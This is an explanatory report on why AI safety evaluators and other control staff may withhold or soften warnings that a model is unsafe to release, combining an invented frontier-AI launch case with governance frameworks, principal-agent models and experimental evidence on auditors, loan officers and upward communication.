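# Why AI safety staff hesitate to report that a system is not safe to release

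## What a red status is and how it travels to the board

A red status is a formal report that a system has failed a safety condition, or that work on it should stop. The colours come from project management, where teams mark their reports green if all is well, amber if there is concern and red if work should stop. At a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general-purpose models, a red status is usually raised by safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities before release. Like risk managers and compliance officers, evaluators are control staff, employed to check risk at a company that earns its money by releasing products.

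The British government's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) reviews large public projects and rates them green, amber or red. In its *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, green means that delivery looks highly likely, and amber means that it looks feasible but has significant problems that managers can still fix. Red means that delivery looks unachievable and that the project should not enter its next phase until its managers have the major issues under control. A red rating also triggers escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority. The review goes to the department's accounting officer, the Treasury and Cabinet Office officials, and NISTA schedules a follow-up review within twelve weeks.

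In its annual report, the same authority counted 34 red projects out of 189, against 109 amber and 29 green (NISTA, 2026). Yet it told readers that a red rating does not mean failure and brings extra help. Both messages are reasonable, but a project owner will find it hard to ask for help by declaring the project unachievable. The owner often has to make that declaration alone, because owners rate their own projects each quarter unless NISTA has supported or reviewed the project in the past six months.

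One result is the watermelon report, green on the outside and red on the inside, which gives the all-clear when the people doing the work know there are problems. Microsoft teams colour the measurements they use to decide whether a product can ship, and *There's No Room For Watermelons*, a Microsoft post for engineers, criticises colleagues who report the status they think managers want. *Watermelon Projects*, an article for project managers, puts more of the blame on the format. Senior leaders ask for one colour per project, and reducing complicated work to a single colour removes most of the detail. If that is right, a report can be misleadingly green without anybody lying.

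### One warning on its way up

In this invented case, the report follows a route loosely modelled on the published procedures of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. An evaluator is testing whether a new model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. The launch is nine days away. In 11 of 40 runs the model scores above the limit the company set for calling it safe, and two sets of tests are unfinished. The evaluator writes this up, adds that the team cannot rule out the danger, and recommends holding the release. Nobody has edited the text yet. The researchers who trained the model and the product staff who scheduled the launch need a different answer, and the evaluator will be working with them again next month.

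The team lead has to fit six such results on one page. The lead writes that the biology results are near the threshold and that the team recommends further runs. Both statements are true, but the lead leaves out the figure of 11 in 40 and the recommendation to hold the release. The lead also has their own plans to defend, because readers may ask why the team did not finish the tests.

The head of safety then weighs the page against everything else known about the model. This step is legitimate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations as one of many sources for the company's risk assessments, alongside outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release. A failed test may matter less if good filters stand between the model and its users. The head writes "amber, with safeguards in place" and sends it to the executives who set the safety team's budget.

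The executive committee decides whether to launch. It edits by asking questions and sending drafts back, and its members have revenue targets and a rival's release date in mind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a call for OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that follow from it. In the invented case, the committee approves the launch with extra monitoring.

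The board committee comes last and receives a slide from the executives' staff with a green dot and the words "biological evaluation complete, safeguards in place". The directors answer for the whole company, and the launch is in the forecast they approved. They cannot ask about the 11 runs because they have never heard of them. Softening is rewording, downgrading or leaving out a warning as it moves up the hierarchy, and it happened here without any single edit being a lie.

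Real companies differ in when and how much they tell their boards. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they have approved a Risk Report, the overall assessment that the company publishes every three to six months. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway. Anthropic has one safeguard that the invented company lacked. Staff comments on the draft, if anyone writes them, go to the chief executive with the report and then to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees can read the final text unredacted, so an evaluator can see how the report treated a result.

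The three lines model is a standard way to separate these roles in corporate governance. The Institute of Internal Auditors reissued it in July 2026 in its *Statements of Position*. Under the model, the people who build something are responsible for its risks, and others within management provide expertise and challenge the builders' work. Auditors, who are independent of management, tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs effectively.

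No auditor reviewed the invented warning. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that internal auditors would give AI company boards a more accurate picture of current risk. Two years later, few companies had promised to involve them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' published safety rules and gave seven of them zero for involving internal audit. They also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores cover only written rules, and practice may be better or worse. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its rules.

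Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the model's 2026 description of those who check is so broad that almost any department fits it, and that some departments, such as information security, both run controls and advise on them. A safety team that designs an AI model's filters and then judges whether they are good enough has the same problem.

### What a safety framework adds

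A red report is only advice on its own, but a safety framework can require the company to hold the release. A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model meets a threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its release plans. An evaluator who reports that a model has reached High is in effect asking the company to hold the launch.

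Reporting a red status can therefore disrupt a company's work. When OpenAI's models reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in August 2026, the consequences included a pause in advanced training and a 20 per cent rise in computing overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold. Crossing one would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause.

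The incentive matters more because the thresholds are hard to assess. That same month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so that less would depend on that judgement. When the decision is a matter of judgement, a reasonable person under pressure can reach the convenient answer honestly, without having to falsify a test result.

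Anthropic's remedy was to drop the commitment to pause. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold now does less damage to the company, but it also has less effect. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to support it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also expect that a published report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the release will provoke far less reaction than a pause would. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where Karnofsky defends the rewrite he led, a critic went further and argued that a company free to change a commitment at any time never made one. This trade-off may be unavoidable, because the more a red status can stop, the harder it is to send.

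Four pressures bear on everyone along the route:

- **Deadline.** With a launch date fixed, each further test becomes a delay that somebody has to justify.
- **Pay.** Bonuses and equity that grow with shipping can leave the person who blocks a release poorer.
- **Career.** That person may also face retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm for having raised a concern.
- **Rewriting.** Managers between the evaluator and the board can each take a little out of a warning, until the directors read something its first author would barely recognise.

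### Unsent, softened, overruled, unrecognised

An unsafe release can happen in several ways. Nobody may have recognised the danger in the test data. The evaluator may have recognised it but never sent the warning, or sent a warning that managers then softened. Or the executives may have read the full red report and overruled it. People tend to conclude afterwards that nobody listened, which is only sometimes true.

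Reporting has failed only when a warning is withheld or softened. Executives who overrule a clear red status have made a decision, possibly a terrible one, and the remedy is to change who has the power to decide. Protecting evaluators also doesn't help with dangers they haven't noticed. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the companies' rules concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

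Real cases can involve both overruled warnings and failures to report. National Savings & Investments (NS&I), the British state savings bank, ran a digital programme that was rated red for two years running, so the worst rating did get through. The Committee of Public Accounts' *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026) records that outside reviewers found the bank often slow to act on their advice, which is closer to overruling than to silence. The committee also blamed a "good-news" culture and weak risk management for leaving decision-makers without the right information, which is a reporting failure.

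In New Zealand, an inquiry into a failed $33 million immigration technology project found that those responsible had dismissed warnings that it would not deliver and had given ministers misleading advice about its progress, according to 1News' *Seven years, $33m, no results* (2026). People seem to have overruled the warnings at one level and kept them from the next. Both projects lost time and money and neither involved AI, but the same sequence could occur in any hierarchy with more than two layers.

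A manager who lowers a red to amber because the test was faulty is doing the job properly. The practical difference between this and softening is whether the manager reports the reason along with the new colour, so that a director could disagree with it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Meeting minutes usually record a warning that was overruled, and earlier drafts show when one was softened. A warning that was never sent may leave no trace, and to outsiders it looks the same as a danger nobody noticed. The evidence therefore underrepresents unsent warnings.

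Economic models can show when a person with given pay and risks would keep quiet, but not how many people are in that position. Experiments can show that a condition causes silence by changing only that condition, though usually with small stakes and strangers in place of a boss. Surveys cover real workplaces and give some idea of how common withholding is, but they depend on candid answers from people who may have learned to avoid candour. Official inquiries can often compel documents and compare the first draft with the one the board saw. They mostly open after something has gone badly wrong, so they reveal little about the firms where a red report worked. For AI companies, the public record consists largely of press reports, company documents and the accounts of people who have left. It is recent and specific, but it over-represents those willing to talk and seldom includes the slide that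 reported the status.

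## Economic models of when an employee reports bad news

An evaluator who suspects a problem is seldom certain that it is real, so sending a red status risks a false alarm. Economists study such choices by comparing what a person could gain and lose from each option. Most of the relevant work uses principal-agent models, in which a principal, usually an employer, depends on effort or information that only an agent, usually an employee, can supply. A simple rule for one employee shows where these models apply.

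### A rule for one evaluator

Take the evaluator from the invented case, who has seen 11 bad runs out of 40 and must decide whether to send a red. Five quantities enter the decision:

- *p*, the evaluator's belief, as a probability, that the problem is real
- *V*, the credit the evaluator gets if proved right
- *H*, the value the evaluator places on avoiding the harm
- *c*, the cost of sending a red at all, right or wrong, such as a lost bonus or an angry manager
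- *f*, the extra cost of a false alarm

The evaluator gains V + H if the problem is real, pays c either way, and pays f as well if it is not. Sending the red is worthwhile when p(V + H) is greater than c + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to:

p > (c + f) / (V + H + f)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which this person will speak up. Let V be 10, H be 75 and f be 10. These values and all the worked figures that follow are illustrative. At a company where c is 20, the threshold is 30/95, or 32 per cent. Where c is 5, it is 15/95, or 16 per cent. An evaluator who sees a one-in-four chance that the model is dangerous will report it where c is 5 but keep quiet where c is 20, given the same test results and the same concern about the outcome.

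With these numbers, credit for being right has surprisingly little effect on the threshold for reporting. Credit alone would lower the first company's threshold to 16 per cent only if V rose from 10 to 105. Abolishing the penalty for false alarms would lower it only to 24 per cent. Most of the motive to report comes from H. If H were zero, an evaluator at the first company would stay silent even when certain, because a red would lose the evaluator 20 and gain them 10.

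### Four layers of managers

In the invented case, the warning passes through the team lead, the head of safety, the executive committee and the staff who draft the slide before it reaches the directors. If each of the four passes on a red warning unchanged with probability 0.7, the chance that it reaches the directors unchanged is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. About three quarters of red warnings would then be lost or altered, even though each layer passes on most of those it receives. With a probability of 0.9 at each layer, 66 per cent would arrive unchanged.

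This also changes how much the board can learn from a green report. Suppose that one release in ten has a serious problem, that the evaluator always sends a red when it does, and that nobody sends false alarms. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 have a problem. In the 0.7 company, 24 of those reach the board as red. The other 76 reach it as green, along with the 900 sound releases. A release reported as green therefore has a 7.8 per cent chance of a serious problem, compared with 10 per cent before any report. In the 0.9 company, the chance is about 3.7 per cent.

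The calculation assumes there are no false alarms, so it counts every downgrade as a mistake, but real managers also catch faulty tests. It treats the layers as independent too, although a chief executive's known dislike of delay could lead all four to soften the same report. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the number of layers matters as well as the honesty of the people in them. With two layers instead of four, and the same 0.7 chance that each passes on a red report unchanged, 49 per cent of red reports would get through.

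Softening also affects the evaluator's decision. The rule counts H in full, as if a red were sure to prevent the harm. An evaluator who expects only 24 per cent of reds to reach the board should count only 24 per cent of H, which is 18. At the company where c is 20, this raises the threshold from 32 to 79 per cent. Even if each layer passes on a red with probability 0.9, the threshold is 43 per cent. People who have seen earlier warnings softened before they reached the board have good reason to stop sending them, and the board will not know that they have stopped, because it never saw the earlier warnings either.

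### Paying for the work that can be counted

A launch bonus raises c if the evaluator would lose it in a delay. A bonus worth 15 raises c from 5 to 20 and doubles the threshold. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives another reason to be wary of such bonuses, which applies even when nobody hides anything.

In their model an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to those measures. One of their examples is a teacher who can drill basic skills, which tests measure, or teach pupils to think, which in the example nothing measures. The best bonus rate for the measured task is:

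α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one makes the other more tiring. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the employee dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²), but the numerator matters more here. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the numerator is 4 − (10 × ½) = −1. The employer should then pay no bonus for the measured task, or even penalise it, although the employer benefits from that task.

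Holmström and Milgrom get a stronger result when the tasks compete for the same hours and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. A fixed wage is then best, even for an employee who does not mind risk. Any bonus for the measured task would lead the employee to spend all their time on it. Without a bonus, the employee is indifferent between the tasks and willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

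A company can easily measure whether its safety team finishes the planned tests by the launch date. It is much harder to measure how well the team looks for dangers that nobody listed, or how plainly it describes them. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gave the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an example of the same problem. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and he thought the push for measurable results had compromised safety. A short delay in repairing a backup system can look almost free of risk, so people under pressure put off the repair.

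One remedy is to split the work between different employees. Holmström and Milgrom modeled an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical employees who put in different total amounts of work. The best division gave one employee all the tasks that were hard to measure and the other all the tasks that were easy to measure. The employer could then pay strong bonuses for the easily measured tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. This supports keeping evaluation separate from product work, and not giving evaluators a launch bonus just because the product team has one.

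Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a fair amount of work for a fixed wage because they like it, which is plausible for safety evaluators. But the employee in their model chooses only where to put effort and has no bad news to hold back. Many AI staff also own shares in their company, so their pay is not really fixed, because a successful launch can raise the value of those shares even without a bonus scheme.

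### Reports that match the boss's opinion

Much of an evaluator's work ends in a judgement that no measure can confirm, and someone senior has to decide whether it was good. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that such subjective assessment gives employees a reason to agree with their supervisors. The incentive comes from the employer's attempt to make them work hard, so it applies even to employees who are not timid or inclined to flatter.

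Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number and an employee who can estimate it more precisely by working harder. The boss also has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only check the employee's work against that rough estimate, and so ends up rewarding answers that are close to it.

Suppose that the evaluator is paid more the closer the report is to the head of safety's own estimate. The evaluator's tests point to a 30 per cent risk, and the head privately thinks it is 10 per cent. If the evaluator has no idea what the head thinks, the best guess is that another competent person would also estimate about 30, so the honest report is also the one most likely to be well paid. If the evaluator knows that the head thinks 10, the best-paid report is 10, and the head learns nothing from it. If the evaluator has only a hint of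 the head's opinion, the report will be somewhere between 10 and 30. The head may take the agreement as confirmation, even though the report partly repeats the head's own opinion.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed that a firm has to choose. They constructed "integrity contracts," under which the employee both works hard and reports truthfully. These contracts resolve the trade-off in theory, but an annual performance review is far from an optimally designed contract.

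Promotion can have the same effect as pay. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modelled employees competing for promotion and found that they become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. A launch can meet both conditions. Executives may have already announced a date, and if the company holds the release, nobody finds out what would have happened. In work described by the University of Michigan's Ford School, game theorists argue that advisers who supported some famous failures, including General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch, may have been acting rationally given their incentives.

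Prendergast's yes-man model fits an evaluator's judgement of what the test results mean better than it fits the results themselves. A count of 11 bad runs in 40 does not depend on the boss's opinion, and a colleague can repeat the runs. A company could easily protect the evaluators' judgement by having them file their conclusions before any executive comments on them, though it could hardly hide the launch date, which also suggests what executives want to hear.

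### Paying for an early warning

Another difficulty for the decision rule is that the evaluator receives V only if proved right, and stopping the release usually makes that proof impossible. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied how an employer should pay for warnings in this situation.

In this model, the employee first decides whether to work hard on a project, and the employer cannot see how hard the employee works. The employee then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it. The employer cancels the project or lets it run, and pays the employee according to what happened. Both care only about expected money, except that the employee also dislikes hard work, and the employer cannot pay less than a minimum wage.

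If the employer cannot cancel the project, it can get honest warnings without paying extra for them. The project runs to its end whatever the employee reports, so the outcome is still evidence of how hard the employee worked. The employer can even act on the warning, as long as it leaves the project alone, for instance by licensing another firm's technology in case its own fails. An AI company would be in this position if its only response to a warning were to prepare an incident team.

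Cancelling a project destroys the evidence of whether it would have failed through bad luck or through the employee's laziness. Yet the employer has to pay something for the warning, or the employee will keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. Levitt and Snyder found that success should earn the most, an early warning less, and a failure that nobody announced the least. Under the best contract, the employer cancels any project whose chance of success is below a cut-off, and the reward for a warning is that cut-off multiplied by the bonus for success. With a cut-off of 36 per cent, for example, a warning earns 36 per cent of the success bonus. An employee whose project has exactly a 36 per cent chance of success is then indifferent between reporting the problem and keeping quiet, and anyone with a worse project prefers to report it.

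An invented project shows the price of this. It earns the company 60 if it succeeds and loses 60 if it fails, so it is worth running only when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A lazy employee's project gets a chance of success drawn at random between 0 and 100 per cent. A hard-working employee gets the better of two such draws, but the work costs that person 1. Setting the minimum wage at zero, Levitt and Snyder's formulas give these results for a company that wants hard work:

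| Company cancels when the chance of success is below | Bonus for success | Reward for a warning | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | 6.0 | None | 16.0 |
| 36% | 8.5 | 3.1 | 18.2 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.5 |

Paying for warnings weakens the motive to work hard, so the company has to raise the success bonus to restore it. Cancelling every losing project doubles that bonus and uses up most of the gain. The company does best by cancelling only the worst projects and letting those with a 36 to 50 per cent chance of success continue at an expected loss. It must be able to promise in advance not to cancel them. A company that cannot keep such a promise gets only the result in the bottom row, and Levitt and Snyder show that it may prefer not to ask for warnings.

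That advice does not apply to dangerous AI models. Levitt and Snyder assume that the employer bears the whole loss from a failure, so it is free to accept some losing projects to keep employees working hard. If someone builds a weapon with an AI model's help, the loss also falls on the victims, who never agreed to that tradeoff.

Their trade-off also applies less to evaluators than to the people who built the model, because evaluators did not train it and have less to lose if it turns out badly. Levitt and Snyder make the same point about independent auditors, who are useful because they have no reason to hide bad news. But they add that an auditor who later discovers a mistake in the audit does have a reason to hide it. An evaluator who approved the previous model and now finds that the test was flawed is in the same position.

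Some employees will report bad news without a reward because hiding it would put them in danger. Levitt and Snyder point out that nobody worries about whether pilots will report a faulty aircraft, since they fly in it, and suggest sending the mechanic along if the mechanic's candour is in doubt. There is no good equivalent for a model release. An unsafe model could harm evaluators along with everybody else, but their share of the danger is small and uncertain, while a delay hurts them the same week.

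The theory's case for rewarding employees when they give a warning, without waiting for proof, does carry over. In the decision rule, this lowers c rather than raising V. The reward has to stay modest, or people will report red just to collect it.

### Hiding who raised the alarm

Part of c may be retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled a principal who wants to act on a monitor's reports about a misbehaving agent, when the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes whenever, and only when, the monitor reports something, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported. The agent also risks little by making the threat, because if it works, the principal doesn't intervene and the agent never has to carry it out. They conclude that a principal who responds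 too closely to reports will stop receiving them.

An organization can protect employees who report problems by making its response deliberately noisy, so that it sometimes intervenes without a report. Suppose evaluators report that 10 of every 100 launches are unsafe. If the board orders outside reviews of only those 10, every manager who faces a review knows that someone on the team complained. If the board also reviews 18 of the other 90 at random, only 10 of the 28 reviews follow a report. A manager who assumed that an employee had caused the review would be wrong almost two times in three, and would have to punish many silent employees to be sure of punishing the one who spoke. Researchers have since tested noisy reporting with garment workers.

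The method adds 18 extra reviews, which may be acceptable. Randomly pausing launches would cost far more, so the method suits audits better than decisions to stop a launch. It also works badly when the manager can read the report, and reports to the board ordinarily go to the team lead first. In a small team, the details of a test will often identify its author even without a name. Noise can protect evaluators only if they can reach the board without going through the people they are worried about.

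*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows that harsher punishment can backfire when there are several potential accusers. In its model, a very large punishment for the offender makes each victim's willingness to report depend on whether others will report too, and the reports can become almost uninformative. One of the proposed remedies is a smaller punishment. The model applies only loosely to AI safety staff, since evaluators are not victims of a crime and a launch team is not an abuser, but it is another reason to think that few evaluators might give a red rating if doing so automatically stopped everything.

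### Staff who care about the outcome

All four models assume an employee who responds to money, effort and threats. Many safety staff took the job because they worry about what AI could do, which the decision rule represents as a large H. This concern can make elaborate pay schemes unnecessary. In the invented project above, the company could pay a flat wage to an employee who worked hard without a bonus. That employee would have no financial reason to hide bad news, so the company could cancel every losing project. Expected profit would be 25, compared with 18.2 under the best incentive contract.

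Bonuses may even do harm among such people. *On the Hidden Costs of Incentive Schemes* (2003) presents a model in which some employees keep agreements that nobody can verify. The more of these employees there are, the weaker the incentives an employer should offer. Employees can infer from strong incentives that the employer expects people to break agreements, and some who would have kept theirs then break them.

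A dislike of lying also encourages honest reporting. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* cites work by Abeler and colleagues, who combined data from 90 experimental studies and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. This should discourage evaluators from reporting a green rating they know to be false, but it does much less to stop them from softening bad news, which they can do without lying.

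Concern about the outcome can also discourage reporting. Suppose the evaluator expects next year's model to be just as dangerous, and fears that a red now will use up the goodwill needed to stop that model. If sending the red would cut the chance of preventing the later harm by 20 percentage points, and that harm also counts for 75, the evaluator loses another 15 by sending it. This raises c from 5 to 20 and the threshold from 16 to 32 per cent, as the lost launch bonus did. An evaluator who cared only about money would not make this calculation. It may be correct, but an evaluator could repeat it before every launch.

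The rule also takes p as given, although the pressures around a launch can change what people believe. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who prefer to feel hopeful about the future and can choose how to interpret bad news. In the model, denial is contagious when one person's denial harms the others, because the harm makes the truth more unpleasant for them to face. At the company with a 32 per cent threshold, an evaluator whose estimate drifts from 35 to 30 per cent in the week before a launch will not send a red, and will sincerely believe that none was needed.

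## Experiments and surveys on withholding bad news

Researchers have tested how pollution auditors, loan officers, restaurant managers and students give and receive bad news. Others have interviewed employees about times they kept silent, or traced what happened to whistleblowers. Of all these people, only the auditors and loan officers judge risk for a living, so they are the closest match to AI safety evaluators.

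### Auditors who depended on the plants they checked

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the plant and to the state regulator. To help keep auditors independent, the rules limit an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. But the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

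Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test the effect of changing those terms. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

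The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the rule in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half at random and put them on new terms:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the readings were.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
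- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants on the old terms, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual air and water pollution in both groups.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for airborne particulates, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors put most readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Such readings passed and were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

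| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for an audit, in rupees | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False passes fell by about 80 per cent. The change also made a clean report much more informative. Under the old terms, auditors passed about 85 per cent of all readings when only 56 per cent complied, so at least a third of the passes were violations. Under the new terms, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent.

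The improvement is hard to attribute to better auditors joining the scheme. Some audit firms worked on both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants on the new terms. A firm could have sent different staff to different plants, but the simpler explanation is that the same people reported differently when the plant no longer controlled their income. This gives an AI company that relies on hiring evaluators of good character a reason to doubt that good character is enough.

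Plants audited on the new terms also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. Accurate reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

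It is harder to tell which part of the reform had the effect, because every plant in the new group got all of it. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks made auditors more accurate at plants on the old terms. But the researchers think the parts depend on each other. A flat fee would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, because auditors known for leniency would still win business, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the tests.

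A frontier AI company also chooses and pays the people who check its models. But it cannot replace an employee as easily as a plant can hire a cheaper audit firm, and many evaluators care more about the result than a contractor might. Some of the Gujarat auditors may also have skipped the measurements to save money, which is different from softening a result they already had. The 29 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often AI evaluators misreport.

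Paying for accuracy would be difficult to copy in full, because it relied on quantities that a second team could remeasure. Nobody could use that method to score an evaluator's statement that the team cannot rule out the danger, so the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described would return for what may be the most important sentence in the report.

### Loan officers who saw less risk

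The auditors on the old terms either knew their figures were wrong or had avoided finding out. Pay can also affect people who are trying to judge sincerely. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked experienced loan officers in India to assess real applications that banks had already processed. They tested different pay schemes. Some rewarded officers simply for approving loans, while others rewarded them for approving loans that performed well and penalised them for approving loans that did not.

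Loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky when they worked under the more permissive schemes. This resembles the drift in belief that can keep an evaluator below the threshold for reporting. Officers might also have adjusted their ratings afterwards to fit a decision to approve, which is hard to distinguish from a real change of mind. In either case, a board that reads only the ratings would see less risk.

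Paying loan officers according to how loans turned out made them screen applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when the payment was delayed. That is a problem for AI companies, where the harm from a bad release might take months to appear or never be traced to the release. An important difference between loan officers and evaluators is that loan officers also bring in the business they judge, like a product manager who signs off on the safety of their own launch.

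### What gets lost on the way up

In *Information Filtration in Organizations*, O'Reilly and Roberts (1974) had people play managers in a personnel department and recorded how much of their information they passed to their superiors. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) reports that the players passed on about 73 per cent of the available information and 72 per cent of the items that independent judges had marked as important. If the players had been leaving out trivia to save their superiors' time, they should have passed on a larger share of the important items.

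Boyles and Wicker ran two similar experiments in which people played roles in research and development projects. Participants favoured important items. In one experiment they passed on 63 per cent of these, compared with 54 per cent of all information, and in the other they passed on 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent. Barndt concluded that a supervisor might be missing a quarter or more of the information the job requires.

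These figures happen to be close to the 70 per cent used earlier to illustrate a warning passing through four managers. The real rate for red reports could be higher, because the experiments counted items of information and people are less likely to forget "hold the release" than a routine staffing detail. It could also be lower, because nobody in the role-plays had a bonus or a launch date to protect.

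Much of the bad news that gets lost may be lost for reasons other than fear. Barndt listed fear of punishment for unwelcome news as only one cause among several. He also pointed out that project staff often cannot see the whole project, so they do not know which details matter to someone else. Conversations move on before people have finished, and subordinates cut a message short when the boss looks tired or impatient. A company could therefore fully protect its evaluators from retaliation and still lose warnings.

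Barndt advised managers to keep telling staff what information the managers needed, and warned against adding standard reports, which he thought wasted time and rarely fitted the situation. That advice suits an unpredictable construction or research project better than a release decision. An AI company knows beforehand that its directors will need the test result, the safety limit and the evaluator's recommendation, so it can require all three on the slide.

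### Ambition, trust and the cost of objecting

Ambition may lead employees to soften bad news deliberately, but the evidence is mixed. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, Read (1962) found that the more employees wanted to move up, the less accurately they communicated with their superiors. Barndt recounts that Athanassiades later found more distortion among ambitious and insecure people in two occupational groups. O'Reilly found only a weak link with ambition, and Burchette and colleagues, who studied four organisations, also concluded that it mattered little.

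Taking away people's chance of promotion would not help much either. In experiments from the 1950s, low-ranking people who could not be promoted sent their superiors more irrelevant material.

The evidence on trust in the boss is more consistent. All four studies that Barndt cites on the question, including Read's, linked greater trust with more open or accurate reporting. These findings are mostly correlations, and frank reporting may itself build trust between employees and their boss. O'Reilly also found that even trusting employees were reluctant to pass on important information when it was unfavourable.

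Weak evidence about ambition does not mean that career costs are imaginary. Ambition describes the employee, whereas the cost of a red report depends largely on how managers treat the person who sends it. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, studied that treatment directly. He compared employees who challenge existing policies or practices with those who speak up to support them. According to the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, he ran three studies:

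- **Restaurants.** Data from 281 store managers and their supervisors showed higher performance ratings for employees who supported existing practice, and lower ones for those who challenged it.
- **Written cases.** Forty-five MBA students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less inclined to adopt the challenger's ideas.
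- **Student teams.** Fifty-one teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. Leaders gave lower ratings to members who challenged them and backed fewer of their suggestions.

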